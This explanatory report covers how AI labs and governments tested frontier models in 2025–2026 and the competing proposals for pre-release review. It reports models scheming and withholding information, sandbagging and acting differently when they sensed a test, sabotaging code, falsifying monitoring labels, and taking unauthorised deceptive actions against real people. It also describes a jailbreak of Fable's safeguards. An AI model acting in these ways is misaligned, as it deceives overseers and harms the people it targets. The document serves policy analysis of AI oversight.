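A review in a week or two may still be possible. OpenAI said the tests were fairly straightforward to run, and its largest sets were roughly 1,200 jailbreak attempts and 1,300 scheming runs per model, which software can get through quickly. But people had to check the grader and work out why a model had failed. Reviewers would also have to adapt the tests to each new release, because the model would be unfamiliar to them. OpenAI recommended more standard testing software to make future rounds easier, and thought that government institutes such as CAISI and its British counterpart could help. Musk's plan of September 2026 would also include shared tests.

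### The dispute over Claude, and talk of a second round

On 1 August 2025, before the two labs had published their results, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had used it in the run-up to GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who called this "a direct violation of our terms of service", which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was normal in the industry, to measure progress and improve safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its own internal tools.

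Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use the API for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) instead reports that Anthropic withdrew the access it had granted for the joint tests, though both labs told reporters that the dispute and the tests were unrelated. Crouse's version fits better with Anthropic's statement.

Whichever account is right, the dispute shows a practical difficulty with peer review. A safety team that wants to know whether Claude can write malicious code and a product team that wants to know whether GPT-5 has caught up with Claude may send very similar requests, and Anthropic would not see the purpose behind them. The two companies disagreed about what testing was acceptable even for models that anyone could buy.

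Both labs nevertheless spoke well of the exercise. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said such work mattered more now that millions of people used AI every day. He said the open question was "how the industry sets a standard for safety and collaboration" despite the money at stake and the competition for staff and users, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. In its report, OpenAI also anticipated "future iterations". Anthropic put more emphasis on publishing its test materials, so that people could assess models without first negotiating a partnership between developers.

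### Later tests of rivals' models

Anthropic followed that approach. In October 2025 it released Petri, a free tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models, and in January 2026 it added 70 scenarios and results for newer models. Also in October, its researchers described a study in which they asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI more than 300,000 questions about conflicting values. The models had distinct priorities, and the researchers found thousands of cases in which the developers' written rules for their models were contradictory or ambiguous. A developer could use such findings to correct its rules, which it couldn't do with a single bad score.

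OpenAI continued its work with Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that o3, o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 all sometimes deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* adds xAI's Grok 4 to the list. It also describes a case in which o3 learned that an honest grade would stop its deployment, then had to grade a record of its own deliberate underperformance. o3 sometimes graded honestly only because it had correctly guessed that it was being tested.

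*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., July 2026) describes how frontier models from several developers behaved as autonomous agents in simulated settings. Some sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems, or coached whistleblowers. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, so a competitor and a government tester were already working together on such tests.

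A lab could run these tests on a competitor's models without offering its own in return. They required less trust than the 2025 exercise and gave the competitor less say in whether the set-up was fair to its model. By the time Musk made his proposal, researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested models that xAI had released.

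## May to August 2026: the US government reviews unreleased models

While the labs were testing each other's released models, the US government was getting access to unreleased ones. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had announced similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. xAI, Musk's company, had agreed to government testing eleven weeks before he proposed that rival labs test models first and governments step in last.

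### What CAISI can see and what it can require

CAISI is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let officials test models before and after release and do research with the developers. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. Government testers could therefore use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers that a rival lab would not have. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

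CAISI looks for threats to national security, such as a model's skill at cyberattacks. It would have had little reason to test GPT-4o for the flattery that OpenAI missed, or to test how Grok 4 responds when asked its surname.

The agreements also don't appear to let CAISI order a lab to act on its findings. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases. If CAISI found that a model could plan an attack on a power grid, it could tell the developer and warn other agencies, but the developer would still decide when to release the model. A rival lab would have about as much power under the first stage of Musk's plan.

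### The order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a more formal process within 60 days. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

Under the order, a lab developing a model that is unusually good at hacking can ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified set of tests. If the model is covered, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days. The lab and the government also choose "trusted partners", who get the model after the government but before the public so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public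 could therefore wait longer than a month.

All of this is optional for the lab. The order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The review also covers fewer risks than the labs' own safety frameworks, because the classified tests measure only cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not count as covered.

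The order gave CAISI a smaller part than might be expected from its May agreements. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency were to lead the work, while the Commerce Department had only a consulting role.

### Anthropic withdraws its newest models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were one model with different safeguards, and only a few partners got the less restricted Mythos. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent a combined thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

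Within two days, Amazon researchers found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic and, by several accounts, the White House.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably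 check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides explained the breakdown differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that recalling models for such flaws would stop nearly all releases in the industry. The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic kept the model up because it thought the flaw was minor, and officials concluded that it wasn't taking the matter seriously.

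Anthropic was probably right about the flaw. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. However, it also shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system normally ask.

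Anthropic changed the safeguards anyway. It worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", although the government had forced the model offline because of a hole in the old ones.

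On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the two models' "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, reports that as conditions of the return, Anthropic agreed to search for weaknesses in its own security, consult officials about upcoming releases and report misuse of its models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the testers and computing power for the tests.

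The government may not have had the legal power to do any of this. Export controls normally cover goods and technology that leave the country or reach foreigners, but Fable's users received only the model's answers, not its files. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, as saying the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that a Biden-era rule would have put model files on the list of controlled items, but that the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

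### Amazon's warning

The reports that Amazon alerted the White House are well supported, although Amazon declined to discuss them. Anthropic confirms that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. Accounts of the phone calls rely on unnamed sources, but several news organisations reported the calls independently. Herrera and Nolan give the fullest account. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models.

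It is less clear whether Amazon volunteered the information. Nolan noted that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable. At least five other companies also called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios.

Amazon competes with Anthropic by developing its own models, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business. Because a shutdown would cost Amazon money, its warning is more credible than the same warning from OpenAI would have been. For the same reason, the case is weak evidence of how ordinary rivals would behave.

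Officials reportedly had other reasons for acting. Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence this was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. There was also a dispute about who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The company named in news reports has denied such ties. The Washington Post reported, according to Herrera and Nolan, that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

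Anthropic had also quarrelled with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the administration had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that this dispute was connected with the export controls. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, said he could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was simply extreme about national security.

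The NSA's earlier push seems especially important. Some officials already wanted controls, and Amazon's call probably gave them an opportunity to act. A rival's complaint about a lab on good terms with the White House might have led only to a meeting.

Even so, the episode is the closest thing to a trial of the last step in Musk's plan. He cited it in the July interview, according to Huxiu's *马斯克对《经济学人》承认：芯片上美国封锁，中国一旦闭环就是领先者……* (2026). It supports his view that a capable competitor can find something in a week or two, since Amazon needed at most two days. It also supports his preference for testing before release. If Amazon had found the jailbreak in May, Anthropic could have trained its classifier without cutting off hospitals and companies that had started to use the model.

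The middle step of Musk's plan, giving the developer a chance to make repairs, worked less well. Anthropic had about a day, and it disputed that there was a serious problem to fix. Musk's plan needs a way to settle such disputes before anyone calls the Treasury. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One criterion is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, Amazon's finding would have scored close to zero on this.

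Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage labs from being open with the government. They might be even less open with a competitor that could pass what it learned to an official.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before Anthropic's models were available again, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

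According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI agreed and opened the preview on 26 June to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. By then, OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month.

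OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on the software underlying the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said it chose a gradual release partly because such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model. But it said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending against cyberattacks.

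Holmberg (2026), citing Axios, reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the model after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. The limited preview had lasted 13 days, about as long as the longer version of Musk's review, and OpenAI had no customers to disconnect. It is hard to say what the delay achieved because the government has not published its findings.

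The request was voluntary, but OpenAI received it less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models offline. One person familiar with the Anthropic case had told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would now avoid crossing the White House. OpenAI could have refused to restrict GPT-5.6, but refusing would have been a considerable risk.

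### The unpublished framework

The process that the June order called for was ready by the start of August, and White House staff presented it on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House did not plan to publish the process and would show the details only to participating companies.

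Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), it covers closed models, whose files the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. A source familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from different agencies review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees may face limits on using it. Those limits would address the gap that Musk's proposal seems to leave for internal use.

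Smaller labs complained that they had little say in rules that a handful of large companies discussed with officials in private, and that the framework seemed to leave out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Developers of these models avoid a month's delay, but some feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that the government had in effect approved, and did not know whether they could submit their own. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese models that worry US officials most, from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

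People who wanted stricter rules also disliked the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules", according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expected something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. He thought the framework was voluntary in name only, as did the left-leaning Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

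Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. It argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the June order made only the benchmarking of models secret, and that the government had already disclosed the framework to private companies. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". A lab outside the process therefore cannot know what standard its competitors' models have met.

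### Whether officials know enough to judge a release

Musk argued for using competitors partly because, in Huxiu's summary, government officials do not understand frontier AI. This seems inconsistent with the record of the government's testers. CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May, often on versions of models that no competitor could get. Anthropic had good reason to resent the government in June, but it still cited CAISI's opinion of its safeguards as evidence that they worked.

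Britain's AI Security Institute has comparable experience. It helped attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, and in July it ran cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the models' cyber safety classifiers switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute reported this itself, Nolan notes, and said it did not fully understand why the models had moved on to real targets. Its testers were skilled enough to bring out important behaviour and described it candidly, but they had given the models internet access without adequate monitoring. Labs made similar mistakes that summer, so this does not show that a competitor would have been more careful.

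Musk has a stronger case against the officials who made the decisions. The June shutdown began with phone calls to cabinet members and senior White House staff. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it rested on no formal tests and no agreed threshold. CAISI could probably have tried Amazon's prompts on a few older models within a day or two and found, as Anthropic did, that the older models did much the same. The government had the knowledge to do this, but the published accounts give no sign that anyone used it before Lutnick sent his letter.

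Outsiders also have less and less information for judging CAISI's work. The administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. If CAISI made a serious mistake about a model, outside researchers would have trouble spotting it.

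Both institutes also depend on the labs for access, which a lab can refuse. Anthropic reportedly did not let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

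## July 2026: Hassabis proposes a standards body and Musk proposes peer review

By July 2026 several lab leaders wanted a more orderly process than the one that had taken Fable offline. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a new American body that would test frontier models before release. Musk had talked to him for a few hours beforehand and recommended a quicker approach, in which the labs would test each other's models. Musk explained the idea publicly in an interview that The Economist published on 23 July.

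### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, argued that commercial and geopolitical competition was making AI advance faster than anyone's understanding of it. He wanted a private standards body under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire first-rate researchers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted independent members to hold a majority and had in mind winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

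The body would first choose a set of benchmarks to decide which models to test. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer published the files. Weaker models from startups or universities would be exempt. Hassabis expected labs to want the frontier label for its prestige. Some smaller labs worried in August that customers would prefer models the government had reviewed, which lends his expectation some support, though it may have been optimistic given that the label comes with a delay of up to a month.

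The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers. For agents, the body could also look for deception and attempts to get around safety measures. It would check some of the developer's choices too, such as whether the model reasons in text that people can read. This review would be much wider than the one in Trump's June order, which measures only cyber capabilities. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months and dropping any that had become too easy. The labs would help write the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

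Labs would begin by submitting models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives 30 days as the minimum, but the essay gives it as the maximum. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year.

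Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares three plans that other lab leaders had recently published. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block releases. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Unlike Musk's proposal, all three plans relied on testers who did not work for a competing lab.

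### How FINRA works

Hassabis based his design on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that supervises American brokerage firms. In April, a Harvard law student had proposed the same model for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), and Google had proposed a version in June.

FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects brokers and punishes those who break the rules. It can do this because federal law requires firms that trade securities for customers to join. FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024) reports more than 3,250 member firms with over 625,000 registered representatives. The industry funds FINRA through fees, and Thomas gives its budget as $1.3 billion, almost as much as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees FINRA.

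Suppose FINRA wants to change how brokers supervise their staff. Committees from member firms comment on a draft, FINRA sends the new rule to the SEC, and the SEC normally asks for public comments before it approves or rejects the rule. The process often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. If FINRA's inspectors later find a firm breaking the rule, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

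Several arrangements are meant to stop brokers from running FINRA for their own benefit. Its board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, and the public members are not allowed to have significant business ties to a broker. The SEC inspects FINRA regularly, and another government office reviews the SEC's supervision every three years.

FINRA's enforcement powers may not be enough. Brad Bennett, who used to run its enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought that at least 13 firms deserved the label, according to Kahn, though SLCG advises securities litigation firms and so has some interest in finding misconduct.

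An AI version would have perhaps a dozen members. Thomas thought this would give each company more power within the organisation but also make it easier to watch, since a frontier lab would find it harder to hide among twelve members than a fraudster does among 3,000 brokers.

### How voluntary review could become binding

Hassabis wrote that mandatory tests "could quickly follow" once the voluntary ones had proved effective, but he did not say who would judge this or under what law. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical reasons for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear plan for making them mandatory, as well as independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

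Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes one that would make membership compulsory, give the body's rules legal force and exempt safety cooperation from competition law. The law would also need to put a government agency in charge, because American courts do not let a private organisation's rules take effect without government approval. A lab that disagreed with a test result could then appeal, much as a broker can. Before such a law passed, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among the labs and protect them from competition lawsuits. Federal agencies could also refuse to buy models that had not met the standards.

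Compulsory membership would give the body a great deal of power. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, pointed out that expulsion from FINRA can shut a firm out of the securities industry, and that an AI version could be as powerful if the law made certification a condition of deployment. People who want dangerous models kept off the market see that power as the whole purpose of the body, but it also makes the choice of board members important.

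The White House was already considering something similar. Citing Bloomberg, Kahn reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a FINRA-like body under the SEC, and that the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Claims Journal (2026) noted that the tests, the funding and the SEC's exact role were all unclear. Thomas thought the SEC was a poor choice because, despite its experience with self-regulators, it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He would have built the supervising agency around CAISI.

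### Musk's support

Although Musk had co-founded OpenAI partly out of fear that Google would control the most powerful AI, he wrote on X that Hassabis's plan was "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions". Altman also called the plan thoughtful, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Even David Sacks, the White House adviser who had defended the action against Fable, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

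Musk's post did not commit xAI to submitting its models to anyone. It is also unclear how much of the plan he agreed with. When Minton Beddoes raised it in the interview, he went straight to his own recommendation, calling it the "easy, quick thing that we can do" and saying it could "evolve to more than that over time". He seems to have seen peer review as a first step the labs could take without waiting for the standards body. He did not say whether peer review should continue once such a body existed.

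### The mechanism, step by step

Musk gave the interview at Tesla's factory in Texas on 20 July, shortly before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, so he wasn't reacting to that incident. The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) describes the proposal in more detail than most news reports did and settles some points on which those reports differ.

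The leading labs would first set up regular calls about safety and security. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted Musk as suggesting one every few weeks, while Il Foglio's *Elon Musk’s version* (2026) says the companies would meet every week or two. Musk said both, first suggesting "once every few weeks" and about twelve minutes later recommending an informal "weekly or bi-weekly call". He probably had no exact schedule in mind, and the labs could easily agree on one.

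Musk proposed that competitors get a week or two to test a new frontier model for harmful effects before its release. He thought "as little as a week" would be enough. Competitors could test the model "via an API or something", so the developer would not hand over its files. He did not say whether they would get a version without safeguards, see the model's full reasoning or test the tools customers would use with it. With ordinary API access, they could repeat much of the testing OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but they could not look inside the model.

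If the competitors found a serious problem, they would tell the developer and could recommend postponing the release. Musk expected them not to be "shy" about this. The developer would then have a chance to fix the problem, but Musk set no deadline and did not say whether competitors would retest the model afterwards. A second test seems essential, because a new filter can block the exact prompts in a report and still miss a slightly different version.

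Musk's clearest statement about the government's role was that officials should step in only when a company was creating a serious danger and would do nothing to lessen it. He was less clear about when they should first hear of the problem. At one point he said that the labs should inform the government if some of them considered a new model very dangerous, and only then added the condition that the developer was doing nothing about it. He could equally have meant that officials would get an early warning and wait, or that they would hear nothing until the developer had refused to act. The difference is large for a developer, since Anthropic had about a day between Amazon's call to the White House and the order to withdraw Fable.

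Reports also differ on whether one objecting lab would be enough. Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary describes a single company raising the alarm, while Il Foglio's describes several. Musk said "some of the leading companies", which implies at least two, but he gave no number and proposed no vote. He then gave the example of Amazon, describing it as if it had acted alone, although at least five other companies had also called officials about Fable. Requiring two or three labs to agree would make it harder for one competitor to delay a launch out of self-interest. But a lab with unusual expertise, say in biological weapons, might then find a real danger and be unable to persuade any other lab in time.

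If the developer still refused to act, the government could limit the model's release. Musk said it should have that power and, referring to Anthropic's treatment in June, that this was "literally what just occurred." He did not discuss what law would allow it, and the legal basis was the weak point of the June order. His plan therefore depends on a legal power that the US government may not have, though the labs could begin the earlier steps by themselves.

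Minton Beddoes asked how soon this should happen, and Musk answered "immediately". When she mentioned people who wanted a system within six months, he said that six months was a long time, given how often labs announced breakthroughs. The only person he mentioned having raised the idea with was Hassabis, though he supposed he would talk to Amodei about it too.

### Chinese labs

Musk thought the arrangement should probably include Chinese companies that develop frontier models. Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, which he considered close to Anthropic's Fable, and he saw a good chance that Chinese labs would eventually lead the field. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* summarises him as wanting the labs to flag risks to both Washington and Beijing. In the recording he says either government could act, since only those two have the power to do so. He probably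 meant that each would deal with its own country's companies. He did not say whether both would receive every warning.

Chinese labs are worth including because nobody can recall a model like Kimi K3, which, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* notes, anyone can download and modify. It is therefore far more useful for competitors to find a fault a week before release than a week after. American export controls would help little. Musk pointed out that the US could ban its own companies from using Chinese models but could not stop the rest of the world from using them.

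American officials would be harder to persuade. Thomas wrote that Congress would not let a Chinese company test the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and he thought Congress would be right. Foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests. According to Kahn, many people also suspected that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Bessent had announced an investigation into whether Chinese companies were taking American labs' technology. Early access to American models would give those companies newer outputs to train on.

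A warning could itself be dangerous. If xAI found a way to make an unreleased Claude model attack power stations, and the arrangement required it to tell both the Chinese and American governments, Chinese officials would learn of the method before Anthropic had fixed the fault. The labs could avoid this by sending the technical details only to the developer and its own government. Thomas describes a more modest form of cooperation, which Google also favoured in the long run, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the other's approvals. Each country would have to place a good deal of trust in the other's tests, but no company would have to give a foreign competitor an unreleased model.

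### Altman and the other rivals

Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether people who insulted each other online could work together, and whether Altman would think Musk was going to "nick all his ideas". Musk replied that competitors would only test the model and would not receive it. That would address the risk of stolen files but not of distillation, which requires only a model's answers. Musk had partly admitted to distillation in court less than three months earlier.

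Musk still said he was "not a fan" of Altman, because OpenAI had turned from a nonprofit that Musk helped fund into a company worth $800 billion. He was much warmer about Anthropic, calling Amodei very principled and saying that nobody he had met there had "set off my evil detector". But he said of Altman, "if we have to talk, we'll talk", and added that they could set aside their differences "for the good of the world".

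That willingness matters most for the calls, which need little else, while testing would also need contracts.

### The argument for using competitors

Musk's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Competing labs have the expertise to find serious faults in a new model within a week or two.
2. They have a motive to report those faults, because they want to keep each other honest.
3. Government officials who are not developing frontier AI can't easily tell whether a model is safe to release.
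4. So competitors should review a model first, and government should act only if the developer refuses to deal with a danger.

The first premise has good support. OpenAI and Anthropic found many faults in each other's models in 2025, and Amazon needed at most two days to get past Fable's safeguards. But Musk overstated Amazon's discovery when he told Minton Beddoes that Amazon, and nobody in government, had noticed the cybersecurity risks of Mythos. Anthropic had announced those risks itself in April, and later in the same interview Musk criticised Amodei for frightening people about them. Amazon had found only a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos.

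That case also shows that competitors would have to test the finished product, with its filters in place. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon and Microsoft, which both develop their own models, were among the 12 launch partners that received Mythos in April. Two months with that earlier model could not have revealed a flaw in safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released to the public. A lab usually has the finished product only shortly before launch, when a delay is most disruptive because customers are waiting and the announcement is already written.

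The second premise is true but proves less than Musk wanted. A competitor gains from delaying a model whether the fault it reports is grave, trivial or imaginary, so it has a motive to exaggerate faults as well as to look for them. A lab that raised false alarms would lose credibility and risk retaliation when the company it had accused reviewed the lab's next model. But fear of retaliation might also persuade two labs to go easy on each other, and a lab might keep quiet about a weakness that its own model shared. For peer review to work, reviewers would have to support their warnings with evidence that others could check, such as the exact prompts and the model's answers.

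The third premise is the weakest, given how many evaluations CAISI had already completed. It is more plausible if Musk meant the senior officials who made the decision about Fable. CAISI was also in some disorder that week. Its director, Chris Fall, had just resigned after about three months, and according to Kahn the administration had replaced its first choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic.

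The premise that officials can't judge whether a model is safe is also a problem for Musk's own plan. The disputes that would reach them are about whether a competitor's warning is sound or the developer's repair is good enough, and they would struggle to judge those too. The best reply is that checking a fault is easier than finding one. An official who could not have invented a jailbreak can still ask an engineer to run it. With Fable, though, everyone could see that the technique worked, and the two sides disagreed about how much harm it could do, which a demonstration does not settle.

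The first two premises are enough to justify giving competitors access, because if they are true, rival labs will find some faults that the developer missed, no matter how skilled the government is. Musk needs the third premise only to argue that officials should go last. Someone who rejects it could accept everything else and have CAISI and the competitors test a model in the same two weeks.

None of the three premises counts against Hassabis's plan, because Musk compared competitors with government officials and left out independent experts. A standards body could hire the same kind of people who work at the labs. Thomas estimated that each engineer would cost roughly $1 million a year, which the industry can afford but the civil service can't. These experts would have the knowledge that Musk thought officials lacked, and they would have no product of their own to sell. Musk's best argument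 against waiting for them is that the labs could start sooner. In July the body had no staff, tests or legal basis, while the labs already had the testers, test software and upcoming model that a first review would need.

### What Musk left open

The biggest gap in Musk's proposal is which models would need a review. He first described the trigger as a model "far more intelligent than anything that already exists", but later spoke only of a new model. Under the first wording, only a lab about to take a large lead would have to submit anything. Musk said in the same interview that Anthropic was the leader and that Fable was clearly the smartest model, so xAI could have examined Anthropic's next big release without having to offer Grok in return. The first wording would also exempt a model that was no more intelligent than its rivals but much more careless. Hassabis's benchmarks would at least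 give every lab the same threshold, although a test of general ability could still miss a dangerous specialized model.

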